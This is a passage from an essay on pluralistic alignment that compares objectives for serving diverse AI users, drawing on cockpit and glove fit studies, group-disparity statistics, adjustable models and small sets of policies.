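In the three-group example, the average shortfall is 0.92 for policy 1, 0.40 for policy 2 and 1.06 for policy 3, so minimising it selects the same policy as the count. But the two methods can select different policies. Suppose one policy leaves nine users half a point short each, and another satisfies eight of them and leaves the ninth 5 points short. The total shortfall is 4.5 for the first and 5 for the second, so the surrogate selects the first policy, even though it accommodates nobody.

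A smooth S-shaped curve is closer to the count. It gives almost no credit well below the pass mark, rises steeply around it, and gives almost full credit well above it. But training can get stuck, because someone far below the pass mark has almost no effect on it. A developer could train with the shortfall first and the S-shaped curve later, then check the result by counting.

Nobody seems to have trained a language model to maximise the fraction of users it accommodates. The nearest work may be *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which applies thresholds to qualities of an answer rather than to people. It proposes that raising an answer's harmlessness score above a threshold may not satisfy people any further, so the system can meet that threshold and maximise something else.

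### What randomising changes

A developer can choose a policy at random for each conversation. A user's average utility is then the average of their utility under each policy, weighted by how often that policy is used. Mean utility across users is likewise a weighted average of the policies' means, so no mixture can have a higher mean than the best single policy.

A mixture can, however, help the worst-off group. Using policy 2 a quarter of the time and policy 3 the rest gives the groups utilities of 5.25, 5.125 and 5.125. The lowest utility rises from 4.5 to 5.125, though still no group reaches 6.

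*MPO* (2025) explains that a worst-off rule is equivalent to maximising a weighted average after an opponent has chosen the weights to make the result as low as possible. In this example, the weights are 0 for group A, 3/8 for group B and 5/8 for group C, so group A, which contains nearly half of all users, has no influence on the choice.

The effect of mixing policies on the accommodated fraction depends on whether the requirement applies to a user's average or to every conversation. An even mixture of policies 1 and 2 gives the groups average utilities of 8, 6 and 3.5. Judged by these averages, it accommodates 80% of users, the same as policy 2 alone, and raises mean utility from 5.92 to 6.46. But group B gets only 5 points in half of its conversations. If every conversation has to be worth at least 6 points, the mixture accommodates only 64% of users at any one time. No mixture can bring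 group C up to 6.

Some requirements clearly apply to every answer. An assistant that gives the right dose of a medicine in only half its answers can't be judged acceptable on average. Even on harmless questions, people may dislike getting different advice when they ask again.

Randomising is more useful when users see several answers and pick one. Suppose 60% of users want a long answer and 40% want a short one. A policy that writes long answers 60% of the time and short ones 40% of the time satisfies 52% of users if it shows each of them one answer. If it shows two independent answers, it satisfies 84% of those who want a long answer and 64% of those who want a short one, or 76% overall. A policy that always writes a long answer satisfies 60% of users however many answers it shows.

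*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) proves a general version. With k answers, the right policy can ensure a probability of at least k/(k + 1) that a user likes at least one of them as much as any single rival answer. That is 67% for two answers and 90% for nine. No method can guarantee more in general. Nash learning can remain near 50% because its answers may all be the same. However, an answer can beat a rival and still be unacceptable to the user, and nine answers are a burden for someone who wanted a short reply.

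### Who bears the cost of each objective

The case for the mean is that it counts every gain and loss equally. Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to, and cared only about their expected utility, would choose policy 1. However, the mean ignores who bears the losses. Choosing policy 1 over policy 2 benefits only group A and leaves each member of group C, which already had the least, with 3 points. The losses would be easier to justify if group A could compensate the others, but users of an assistant have no way to do that.

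The accommodated fraction suits requirements where exceeding what is needed adds little value, such as legible text or a correct dose. It also prevents a few enthusiastic users from outweighing many whom the assistant fails. But it ignores how badly the assistant serves the people it excludes. Policy 2 would score 80% even if it were worth nothing to group C. A developer rewarded for the number of people accommodated would concentrate on those just below the pass mark and neglect those furthest from it. The result also depends on the pass mark. At 4.5, policy 3 accommodates everyone, and at 6.5, policy 1 accommodates the most people.

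A worst-off rule gives priority to the people whom the other two objectives can leave poorly served, but it can make other users much worse off. Choosing policy 3 over policy 2 raises the lowest utility by half a point but lowers utility by 1 point for each user in group A and 2.5 points for each in group B. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups, so a developer could defend any of the three policies as the fairest to the worst-off. With three groups, the rule selects policy 3. If the developer merges groups B and C, the merged group's average utilities under policies 1, 2 and 3 are 4.2, 5.8 and 4.9, and the rule selects policy 2. If everyone is in one group, it selects policy 1.

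Majority voting avoids comparing utilities and gives each user an equal say, but it ignores how much people care. Quantile fairness also avoids the comparison, but it treats a person who would be mildly annoyed the same as one who couldn't use the assistant at all.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits several of these methods with making the rule for combining preferences more explicit. A developer can also combine objectives by setting a minimum for every group, then maximising the accommodated fraction among the policies that meet it. A minimum of 4 points excludes policy 1, which falls below it for group C. Of the two remaining policies, policy 2 has both the larger accommodated fraction and the higher mean. The minimum still depends on how the developer defines the groups, but it limits how badly the policy can treat the people it doesn't accommodate.

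## Finding which groups are left out

A developer who sets a minimum for every group has to know how well the policy serves each one, and the overall accommodated fraction doesn't show this. Suppose women are 5% of pilots. A cockpit that fits every man and no woman accommodates 95% of pilots, so it would pass a military standard that requires 90%.

### Who fits the T-38

The designers of the T-38 worked from the 5th to 95th percentiles of male pilots the Air Force measured in 1950. To find out who fits the aircraft, Zehner put 22 small people in full flight gear into the cockpit. He measured how far down each could see over the nose, and how far each could reach past the controls or fell short of them. Regression on these results gave three minimum measurements for a pilot with the seat fully raised: an eye height of 29.75 inches for the view, a combined thigh and lower-leg length of 43 inches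 for the rudder pedals and brakes, and an arm span of 66.5 inches for the throttle.

Pilots with higher eyes can lower the seat. Each inch they lower it brings them half an inch closer to the pedals and 0.9 inches closer to the throttle. Zehner therefore calculated the lowest seat position that still gave each person in his samples an adequate view, and checked whether the person could reach both controls from there. The table gives the percentages who passed. "Eligible" means within the Air Force's size limits for pilots, and "pooled" is the sample with the ethnic mix of college graduates.

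| Group | All women, all three tests | Eligible women, view | View and pedals | All three | Eligible men, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European-American | 36 | 96 | 86 | 73 | 86 |
| African-American | 10 | 62 | 62 | 61 | 84 |
| Hispanic-American | 7 | 82 | 69 | 54 | 78 |
| Asian-American | 7 | 76 | 57 | 50 | 70 |
| Pooled | 27 | 86 | 71 | 63 | 91 |

In the pooled sample, 37% of eligible women failed, as did 50% of eligible Asian-American women. Zehner puts the figure for men at 12%, made up of the 9% who were too small and about 3% who would be too tall for the instructor's rear seat.

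The men's figures are less reliable than they look. An intermediate table shows only 82% of eligible men passing the view and pedal tests, which can't be right if 91% passed those two and the throttle test as well. The pooled figure for men is also higher than the figure for any group in the pool, so the samples must differ. But even if 18% of men failed, women's failure rate would be twice as high.

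The T-38's pooled accommodation rate, which counts men and women together, looks good when few of the pilots are women. *Designing Military Cockpits to Support a Broad Range of Personnel Body Sizes* (Lindsey, Ganey and Carroll, 2019) cites a Navy study which found that women were 4.7% of the actual Navy and Marine population but 40% of the reference database. The T-38 would accommodate 90% of pilots if 4.7% of them were women, but 80% if 40% were.

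The three tests exclude different people for different reasons. Nearly all the African-American women who failed did so on the view test, because their torsos are shorter on average and their legs longer. Some Asian-American women failed each test. Raising the seat would help the first group but move the second further from the pedals. In Zehner's example, a person 58 inches tall falls 4.1 inches short of full rudder with the seat fully up. If engineers raised the seat another 3 inches to give that person the required view, the shortfall would grow to 5.6 inches. A developer should likewise record which requirement each excluded user fails, because two groups with the same fraction of users accommodated may need opposite changes.

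Many of the pilots who failed were flying the aircraft anyway. Zehner thinks they had learned to stretch or to fly with a loose harness, or had never met an emergency that required full rudder or throttle at once. People who work around a bad fit are easy to miss in complaints and accident reports. An assistant's users can also work around a bad fit, for example by pasting every answer into another program to shorten it.

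### People excluded before the count

Zehner's figures for eligible pilots leave out the many people who didn't meet the size limits. Nobody below the minimum sizes passed all three tests, so dividing the first column of the table by the fourth gives the share of women who were eligible. It is about 49% for European-American women and between 13% and 16% for the other groups. The T-38 fits 10% of all African-American women, but a report that covered only serving pilots would show 61%.

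*Female Pilot Accommodation in the UH-60M* (2002), a US Army memorandum, reports the same pattern for a helicopter. An anthropologist combined cockpit tests of 71 female pilots with computer models of bodies to estimate what share of women could reach every critical control. The estimate was 90% for women who met the Army's size rules for helicopter pilots, but 51% for all female soldiers.

The approval rate for exceptions to a rule doesn't show how many people the rule keeps out. Between 2015 and 2019, the Air Force approved 87% of waiver requests from applicants outside its height limits, but as Air & Space Forces Magazine points out, nobody knows how many people never applied. The limits disqualified about 44% of American women in their twenties, and the Air Force dropped them for pilot applicants in 2020. Similarly, a developer who offers special settings on request can't tell from the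 requests how many people need them but don't know they can ask.

### What a pooled sample hides

Zehner's pooled sample was about 85% European-American, with 5% each from Hispanic-American, Asian-American and African-American women. He took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for the pooled women's height, sitting height and buttock-to-knee length, then counted the women who were within all three ranges. They made up 80% of the whole sample and 84% of European-American women, but only 77% of Hispanic-American, 58% of Asian-American and 53% of African-American women. If no African-American women had been within the ranges, the overall figure would have fallen by less than 3 percentage points.

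Boundary cases reduce this problem but don't remove it. Zehner compared the extreme bodies from the pooled sample with those he got by analysing each group separately.

| Measurement (inches) | Range from the pooled sample | Range from separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Women's arm span | 56.2–73.6 | 55.5–74.7 |
| Men's arm span | 63.0–80.0 | 60.4–82.0 |
| Women's buttock-to-knee length | 19.6–25.9 | 19.1–26.2 |
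| Men's buttock-to-knee length | 21.0–27.2 | 19.7–27.8 |

In every row, the longest limbs come from the African-American sample and the shortest from the Asian-American one. The pooled cases missed both, although the shell they were drawn from enclosed 99.5% of the pooled sample. That shell leaves out only one person in 200, but if everyone left out belonged to a group that makes up 5% of the population, a tenth of that group would be left out.

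To remedy this, Zehner ran the analysis once for each group, kept the most extreme version of each boundary case, and dropped the cases that a more extreme one made unnecessary. This left ten bodies for both sexes. He decided against mixing the four groups in equal numbers because the method assumes a normal distribution, which the mixture would not have. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society similarly warns that a shell drawn around men and women together may miss the boundaries of each sex.

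Analysing each group separately makes the designer's job harder because the design has to cover a wider range of people. For men's arm spans, the range grows from 17.0 to 21.6 inches, or by 27%. An AI developer who picks boundary users from a sample dominated by one country should expect to leave out some groups too, and could also analyse each group separately if each has enough people.

### A separate target for women

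In the 1990s, Congress and the Department of Defense tried to prevent another T-38 by directing that the next basic trainer for the Air Force and Navy, bought under the Joint Primary Aircraft Training System (JPATS), should fit a much wider range of bodies. Zehner gives the requirement as 97% of women in the military, without the usual minimum heights. Lindsey and colleagues give it as 95% of men and 95% of women. Under either version, a manufacturer could no longer make up for excluding women by fitting more men.

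The Air Force also gave manufacturers numbered body cases to design for. Two additions, cases 1 and 7, extended the range down to a height of 58 inches and a sitting height of 31 inches. Lindsey and colleagues report that the resulting aircraft, the T-6, accommodates 98.6% of Air Force women, compared with 86.3% for its predecessor, the T-37, and 27.2% for the T-38.

Fitting every case doesn't guarantee that a design fits the target percentage of people. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a cockpit may only just fit case 7 and not fit someone of similar size with longer legs. A woman the size of case 7 can also learn to fly in the T-6, the first aircraft in a pilot's training, but not fit the T-38, which future fighter pilots train in next, or the F-15 and F-16 fighters. Similarly, an assistant may serve someone well in conversation and then pass their request to a separate system that doesn't.

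The data behind a target also go out of date. When the Air Force drew up the JPATS cases, about 13% of its personnel were non-white, and by 2019 the share was 28%. In the Navy study, 24% of people weighed more than the heaviest person in the reference database. An AI assistant's users can change faster than an air force's personnel, so a developer can't rely on a two-year-old check of which groups are left out.

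### The price of a more even fit

*Limiting disproportionate disaccommodation in design for human variability* (2014), a study in the journal *Ergonomics*, examines disproportionate disaccommodation, a markedly higher rate of exclusion in one group than in others. The study finds that common design strategies cause it unintentionally, that minorities are at greater risk, and that it leads to disproportionate injuries. It also compares the accommodation and cost of three methods of designing for demographic differences with those of a baseline.

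A simplified example shows why there is a trade-off. Suppose 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another, whose average eye height is 1.5 standard deviations lower. Eye height is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and a seat fits everyone whose eye height is within its range of adjustment.

| Design | Range, in standard deviations | Larger group served | Smaller group served | Everyone |
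|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest range that serves 90% overall | 3.60 | 93% | 67% | 90% |
| Same range, moved to treat the groups equally | 3.60 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Smallest range that serves 90% of each group | 4.09 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Range that helps the smaller group at no loss to the larger | 4.25 | 93% | 90% | 92% |

The first and third designs have the same overall fraction, so a designer who reports only that figure has no reason to pay for the extra adjustment. Moving the range without widening it costs nothing to build but excludes more people in total. Widening it by 18% removes most of the disparity without making either group worse off, although the extra travel may be expensive or impossible in a real cockpit.

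The trade-off in the second row applies to language models whenever one fixed behaviour has to serve both groups. This is also why training for the worst-off group can make the model work less well for the majority. An adjustable assistant is closer to the last row. The extra range may be easy to offer, but users have to find the right setting.

The size of a disparity depends on how the designer expresses it. On the pooled figures, the T-38 excludes 37% of eligible women and 9% of eligible men, so women are about four times as likely to be excluded. The T-6 excludes 1.4% of women. If it excluded 0.1% of men, women would be 14 times as likely to be excluded, and by that measure the T-6 would be less fair than the T-38. Comparing the fractions served can instead understate a disparity, because their ratio is close to 1 whenever nearly everyone in both groups is served, even if one group is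 excluded far more often. Publishing the fraction for each group is safer, and readers can calculate the ratios themselves.

Even when equal fractions of two groups can use a design, it may harm one group more. Lindsey and colleagues cite tests of a board strapped to the pilot's leg to hold papers or a tablet. During an ejection from a T-38, it gave women up to a 4.5% chance of a broken thigh bone, compared with 2–3% for men. Both sexes can use the board, so a count of who can use it would not show this difference.

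### Group gaps in AI models

Preference studies find differences between groups. In HUMAINE, models' ranks changed most with age. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* found that pooled training matched minorities' preferences only about 40% of the time.

Neither result measures the accommodated fraction. Rankings show which model a group likes best, but not whether the group likes any of them. If people over 70 found every model half as useful as younger people did, both groups could still rank the models in the same order. A match rate of 40% is also ambiguous, because the other 60% of answers might be unusable or only slightly less welcome.

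To find a group that all the available models serve badly, a developer has to ask its members whether the models' answers meet each requirement. Some groups may be more reluctant than others to call an answer unacceptable, so it helps to apply the cap on regret as well.

Errors in the answers also make groups look more alike. Suppose a survey wrongly classifies 10% of the people an assistant serves and 10% of those it doesn't. If the assistant serves 90% of one group and 60% of another, the survey results would be 82% and 58%, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 24. If errors are more common in one group, perhaps because of a poor translation, the survey can show a gap where none exists.

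### When the group is the wrong unit

Grouping people by demographics is useful in cockpit design because average body measurements can differ widely between groups. African-American women's average sitting height is 1.4 inches below European-American women's, a difference of one standard deviation in the pooled sample. Preferences, however, often differ more within groups than between them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found wide differences in preferences within every country they surveyed.

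The further apart two groups' averages are, the more a person's group indicates about whether a design will serve them. Suppose a design is centred on the larger group's average and serves anyone within 1.5 standard deviations of it. It serves 87% of that group. If a second group's average is 1 standard deviation away, the design serves 69% of that group, and a comparison by group shows the problem. If the second average is only 0.3 standard deviations away, the design serves 85%. The comparison shows almost no disparity, although the design excludes about one person in seven from both groups. The excluded people share a preference far from the middle, and they could be of any age or nationality.

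Grouping users by similar preferences is often a better way to find whom an assistant leaves out than grouping them by demographics. Suppose 8% of users need plain text because of the software they use, and they are spread evenly across ages, sexes and countries. A model that always uses tables fails all of them, but it accommodates the same fraction of every demographic group.

Checking by age, sex, language and disability still matters, because a disparity along those lines can be unjust even when the label predicts little about any one person. Some labels also predict a specific need very well. Blindness is a poor predictor of how cautious someone wants an answer to be, but a good predictor of whether they can use a diagram.

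### How many people a group needs

The T-38 figures show that a group can be too small to give reliable percentages. Zehner started with 100 Asian-American women, of whom 14 were eligible to be pilots. Eleven passed the view test, eight could also reach the pedals, and seven passed all three tests. He called the resulting percentages "very gross estimates".

For a group of n people of whom a share p passes, a reliable 95% confidence interval is

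(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For seven out of 14, this gives 27% to 73%. Statisticians call this range the Wilson interval. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small groups. If all 14 women had passed, it would give 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 78% to 100%.

Now suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant that serves 90% of users overall also serves people who use screen readers. In a sample of 50 screen-reader users, it meets every requirement for 31, or 62%. The interval is 48% to 74%, so the developer can be confident that these users are worse off, but not whether the assistant fails a quarter of them or half. The number of people needed to estimate a share p to within a margin m is about

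1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

With p at 0.62 and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 360 people. If 1% of users have screen readers, a random sample would need 36,000 people to include that many. Recruiting 360 of them directly is far cheaper. The developer can then weight them at their true 1% when calculating the overall fraction, as researchers could do with the ethnic groups that the Army's survey oversampled.

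These intervals cover only the chance variation in who was sampled. Zehner's limits were also estimates. Because 29% of the women in his pooled sample had an eye height within half an inch of the limit for the view, a small error in that limit would change the result for many women. A developer should therefore recalculate each group's fraction with a slightly stricter and a slightly looser pass mark.

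### Combinations and unlabelled clusters

Checking one trait at a time can miss people who have two. Suppose an assistant serves 30% of people who are both over 70 and writing in their second language, and 90% of everyone else. If one in ten people over 70 is writing in a second language, the assistant serves 84% of the over-70s, which looks like a mild problem with age. Similarly, in the T-38 table, the pooled sample of women has a pass rate of 27%, but three of the four ethnic groups in it have rates of 10% or less.

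The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five age bands, six regions and three levels of education make 180 groups, which would need 9,000 people at 50 per group. With separate 95% intervals, about nine of the 180 groups would appear to differ from the average by chance even if the assistant served them all equally. The developer can require a difference of about 3.6 standard errors instead of 1.96, but then needs more than three times as many people to detect the same gap.

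Another option is a statistical model that pulls each small group's estimate towards the average, because extreme results in small groups are often luck. This reduces false alarms, but it can also hide the groups the developer is looking for. If a group of ten has a fraction of 40% and the model gives it a weight of a quarter, the estimate becomes

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 90% = 77.5%.

The raw count should appear beside the adjusted figure, and a low count is a good reason to recruit more people from that group. It also makes sense to choose a few combinations in advance, where there is some reason to expect problems, and to treat any findings from the rest as leads to investigate.

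To find a cluster that nobody has named, the developer splits the sample at random into two halves. In the first half, a program searches people's stated preferences, the topics they ask about, their language and their device for the traits that best separate those the assistant fails from those it serves. It might find that the assistant fails most people who use it by voice and ask for instructions. The developer writes down that description, then counts how many of the matching people in the second half are accommodated.

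The second half is necessary because a search always finds some group that looks poorly served, even if only by chance. If an assistant serves 90% of people and a program sorts them into 20 random clusters of 50, the assistant will typically serve only about 82% of the worst cluster. In a fresh sample, it would serve about 90% of the people who match that cluster's description, whereas a real problem would show up again.

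The search can use only what the developer has recorded. If nothing in those records separates the excluded people from the rest, they may have little in common, or they may share something that the survey didn't ask about. The developer can interview 20 or 30 of them, watch them use the assistant, and update the next survey to ask about any need that keeps coming up.

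## Choosing between one behaviour, an adjustable model and several models

When a fixed design excludes too many people, ergonomists can accept the loss, make the design adjustable, or produce it in several sizes. AI developers can similarly keep one behaviour, make the model adjustable, or offer several models. They can also combine these options, just as a chair can come in two sizes and be adjustable.

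Clothing makers routinely accept that their sizes won't fit everyone. According to Choi, Garlie and Mitchell (2016), in *Effects of Anthropometrics and Body Size Changes*, a civilian sizing system usually fits 65% to 85% of people. Anyone else can go to a tailor or try another brand. US military protective equipment often has to fit 98% of soldiers, because armour that fits badly may not protect them. HFES gives the example of a fire-retardant glove designed to fit 90% of soldiers, but adds that everyone exposed to the hazard should still get gloves, custom-made if necessary. Likewise, a developer could ignore some people's taste in emoji, but should make sure that everyone can read the dose of a medicine.

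### What adjustment gains

Suppose a design has ten unrelated dimensions, and its fixed setting on each one suits 90% of people. It then suits 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of people on all ten. If the designer makes five of the dimensions adjustable enough to suit everyone, that share rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%.

The gain from making some dimensions adjustable depends on how much the misfits overlap. Consider a fixed design with ten dimensions, each of which fits 90% of people, and an adjustable version that fits everyone on five of them. If the same 10% of people are misfits on all ten dimensions, the fixed design already accommodates the other 90%, and the adjustments help nobody because the excluded people still don't fit on the remaining five. If each person is a misfit on exactly one dimension, the fixed design accommodates no one, and the adjustable version accommodates half the population. A record of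 which dimensions each excluded user doesn't fit shows which case applies.

A control also has to change one thing without making another worse. HFES describes car seats that slide along a slope, so that moving closer to the wheel also raises the driver. Someone who needs to be closer but not higher can't get a good position. An assistant would have the same fault if its "brief" setting also removed warnings.

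### Four sizes of glove

South Korean soldiers wear tactical gloves that come in four sizes. In *Development of optimal sizing system for tactical gloves*, Hong and Choi (2023) asked 30 men with tactical training to try 18 experimental sizes at rest, in a shooting position and while holding a rope, and tested their dexterity and grip. The men could manage with a glove up to 7.3 mm smaller than the one they preferred, but no more than 2 mm larger, because loose fabric got in the way of the trigger and slipped on the rope.

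Hong and Choi applied these tolerances to the hand measurements of 1,341 men in their twenties and thirties. The current sizes fit 65.3% of them, while four sizes with different dimensions would fit 86.4%. The table shows the hand lengths that each size fits, in millimetres.

| Size | Current gloves | Proposed gloves |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 173–182 | 166–176 |
| Medium | 178–187 | 175–185 |
| Large | 183–192 | 182–191 |
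| Extra large | 188–197 | 189–199 |

The current sizes are 5 mm apart, so each overlaps its neighbour by about 4 mm and many men could wear either of two sizes. The proposed sizes overlap less and together cover 33 mm instead of 24. They also widen by 2 or 3 mm from one size to the next, instead of 5. Adding sizes beyond the fourth would have reduced the total misfit very little. Hong and Choi calculated these results from measurements and have not yet tested the new gloves on soldiers' hands.

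Sizes also go out of date. Choi and colleagues compared soldiers from 1988 and 2012 using an old size chart for US Army body armour. The share of men who needed a medium fell from 55% to 36%, while the share who needed an extra large or larger rose from 2.5% to 17%. Part of the change came from the later survey including reservists, who tend to be broader. A set of policies would also need updating.

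### Settings, profiles and sets of policies

An assistant that follows instructions is already an adjustable policy, meaning one model whose behaviour a user or context can shift within a set range. For example, a user can write "answer in two sentences" or choose a setting that the developer's software adds to every conversation as an instruction.

A developer can also train the policy to take a user profile as part of its input. The profile might contain facts the user has stated, such as reading English as a second language, or guesses based on past conversations. A third method uses a personalised reward model, which scores responses using an individual's estimated weights on each feature. The developer can train a policy against those scores. To use less computation, the developer can instead have an ordinary model write several answers and send the one with the highest score.

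The closest counterpart to sizes is a small set of policies, each serving many users. The developer can assign a policy to each user or let users choose.

Published behaviour specifications already limit adjustment. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sorts its rules by who can override them. Users can change style defaults, such as tone and length, and the model can infer such a change from context. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override the top level of rules, such as the ban on helping to create weapons of mass destruction. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses can adjust behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within what the business allows. For instance, users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. Under the constitution, Claude should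 also examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. The glove wearers' tolerances were similarly lopsided, since an error in one direction was more dangerous than in the other.

### How few policies might be enough

As preferences differ on more dimensions, the number of separate models needed to cover them grows much faster than the number of controls needed on one adjustable model. If each model covers half the range that people want on each dimension, it takes two models to cover one dimension, four to cover two, and 1,024 to cover ten. An adjustable model needs only ten controls to cover ten dimensions. A small set of models is practical mainly when preferences form a few clusters or vary together, as the length and width of hands do.

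Extra policies also bring diminishing returns. In the earlier three-group example, policy 1 alone had the highest mean utility, at 7.00. If every user gets whichever of policies 1 and 2 suits them better, the mean rises to 7.84, and adding policy 3 raises it to 8.14. The accommodated fraction is 80% in both cases, the same as with policy 2 alone, because none of the three policies reaches group C's pass mark.

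In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a small set of policies that includes a nearly ideal one for every user. They assume that users care about the same few qualities, such as helpfulness and brevity, but give them different weights. Their algorithm lays out a grid of possible weightings, trains policies for some of them, and discards any policy that the others make unnecessary.

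The algorithm avoids most of the training by using the same convexity argument that justified boundary cases. Suppose someone who cares only about brevity would value their best possible policy at 8, and someone who cares only about helpfulness would value theirs at 6. Then no policy can be worth more than 7 to someone who weighs the two equally. If an existing policy is already worth 6.9 to that person, a new one could add at most 0.1, so the algorithm doesn't train one. In an experiment with four qualities, the grid had 14,911 weightings, but the algorithm trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five.

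Across four tasks, with maximum set sizes ranging from three to six policies, the algorithm's sets usually had smaller worst-case losses than sets of the same size based on evenly spaced or random weightings. As with the gloves, even spacing can waste a place in the set. When Kim and colleagues asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the middle policy of an evenly spaced set of three gave almost the same answer as one of the extremes. The algorithm instead chose a 70–30 weighting that gave a distinct answer.

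The scores in these results came from automated judges, not people, and the models had only 3 or 7 billion parameters. The weights also can't be negative, so if brevity is one of the qualities, the method can represent someone who doesn't care about it but not someone who wants longer answers, unless the developer adds length as a separate quality.

### Sets that match the split in opinion

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn a set of reward models from disagreement among annotators. They want the set to be "pairwise calibrated", meaning that if, for example, 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. They train the models one at a time, each on the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to reproduce. The data must include several people's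 judgments of each pair of responses but don't need to identify the annotators.

The researchers tested this on three datasets of human judgments and one of simulated judgments. Sets of two to four reward models often had a noticeably smaller squared error than any single model that always sides with the majority could have. The gains tapered off at around six models. A model that always sides with the majority is easy to beat when opinion is divided, because it treats a 60% majority as 100%. An ordinary reward model can predict a 60–40 split from the gap between two scores. The advantage of a set is that the developer can train a different policy on each model.

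A calibrated set of reward models may still fit no user. Suppose half of users want long, cautious answers, half want short, bold ones, and everyone cares more about length than caution. Users then split 50–50 on any two answers that differ in length or caution. A set with one model that prefers long, bold answers and another that prefers short, cautious ones also splits 50–50 on every such pair. The set is perfectly calibrated, but neither model matches any user. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different mixtures of people can produce the same shares, which is another reason to record who made each choice.

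They suggest three ways to use the resulting policies, which correspond to the three forms of pluralism. The first is to show users the answers from all the policies or merge those answers into one. The second is to let each user have the policy that suits them, and it is the only one of the three that works like issuing sizes. The third is to pick a policy at random for each request.

### Matching people to policies

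Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, report what looks like a large gain from a small set. From about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models, in 116 languages, they fitted one ranking to all the votes and others to subgroups defined by language and task. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability. At the same probability threshold, the global ranking covered 21% of votes, while five rankings together covered over 96%. The researchers also chose six models that covered twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking.

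A vote counts towards the 96% if any of the five rankings predicts it, so the ranking is in effect chosen after the vote is known. The figure therefore doesn't mean that five policies would satisfy 96% of users. One ranking with large gaps between models, together with its exact reverse, would cover every decisive vote without showing who prefers what. Arena's data also don't identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues treat each vote as a separate user.

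The findings about language are more useful, because a developer knows a user's language before answering. Rankings for a single language or language family separate the models much more clearly than rankings for random groups of votes. Grok-4, for example, is in the global top five but comes last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. This may reflect differences in how well models write each language rather than differences in speakers' tastes, but either way, language helps developers choose a model.

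How accurate the matching must be depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose 80% of users need one policy, 20% need another, and neither group accepts the other's. Giving everyone the majority's policy serves 80% of users. A matching system that is right for 75% of each group serves 75% of users, so the developer would do better with a single policy. With two equal groups, the same system would raise the fraction of users served from 50% to 75%. In the first case, matching lowers the total but raises the fraction served in the smaller group from 0% to 75%, which is another reason to report each group's fraction separately.

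Predicting what an individual wants is still hard, as the small gains from personal weights showed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user, and finds that larger models aren't reliably better. In three subject areas, a reward model with 7 billion parameters was right 66% to 75% of the time, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family was right 63% to 67% of the time.

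Letting people try the policies and choose may be more reliable than relying on the weights they state. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still dislike the policy trained with those weights. A menu of presets with sample answers lets users judge the behaviour itself. Choi and colleagues describe a fit test in which trying on the equipment revealed that a size chart had assigned people sizes larger than their best fit.

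### When companies compete

A company may also have aims that conflict with its users' interests. An assistant from a drug manufacturer, for example, might steer doctors towards that company's products. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study whether competition can correct this. In its model, each company first commits to how its assistant will converse, and each user then chooses the assistant that leads them to the best decisions for themselves.

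The main result assumes that, for each user, some weighted sum of what the companies want from that user, with no negative weights, roughly matches what the user wants. Suppose a patient will take one of two drugs, and each manufacturer values the patient's health plus a sale of its own drug. One manufacturer makes a sale either way, so which drug is better according to the sum of their aims depends only on the patient's health.

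If companies can give each user a different policy, this condition guarantees that every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that has the information all the companies share. The guarantee holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no company can gain by changing only its own policies. If each company has to offer everyone the same policy, the assistants may reveal almost nothing useful in some equilibria. A company might withhold a fact because it would lead some users to decisions the company dislikes, even though other users need that fact. With personalisation, companies compete for each user separately, so one user's interests no longer affect what a company tells another.

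Collina and colleagues tested the condition on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. The condition held approximately, and more closely as they added models, though some groups were harder to match than others. Errors were about 40% larger for a stricter condition, which can protect users without personalisation.

The result assumes that users know how well each assistant serves them and draw the right conclusions from its answers. But a patient often can't tell whether medical advice was slanted, even afterwards. The result therefore applies best to tasks where users can check the outcome and easily switch to another assistant.

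### Why testing the extremes is no longer enough

Boundary cases are less useful when a developer offers several policies, because satisfying them no longer guarantees satisfying the users between them. Suppose the developer offers policies at −2 and +2, and each user accepts anything within 1 of their ideal. Users at −2 and +2 get exactly what they want, but a user at 0 is 2 away from both policies and accepts neither.

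If users' ideals are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, these two policies serve 31% of people. A single policy at 0 would serve 68%, and two policies at −1 and +1 would serve 95%. A boundary test with users at −2 and +2 would pass the first pair but fail the single policy, which serves more than twice as many people.

The guarantee fails when users can choose between policies, because each user's regret is then the minimum of their regrets under the available policies. Regret under each policy is convex, but the minimum of several convex functions may not be. It can be low at both ends and high in the middle.

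HFES recommends distributed cases for such designs, meaning test users spread throughout the population. They must be close enough together that the design doesn't miss the people between them. Suppose the developer tests users whose ideals are 0.5 apart. Everyone between two test users is then within 0.25 of one of them. If every test user is within 0.75 of some policy, everyone in the tested range is within 1 of a policy and therefore served.

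Testing every combination of five evenly spaced positions on ten dimensions would require almost 10 million test users, so a random sample is again the better choice. HFES notes that with a random sample, the designer also doesn't need to know in advance which measurements matter.

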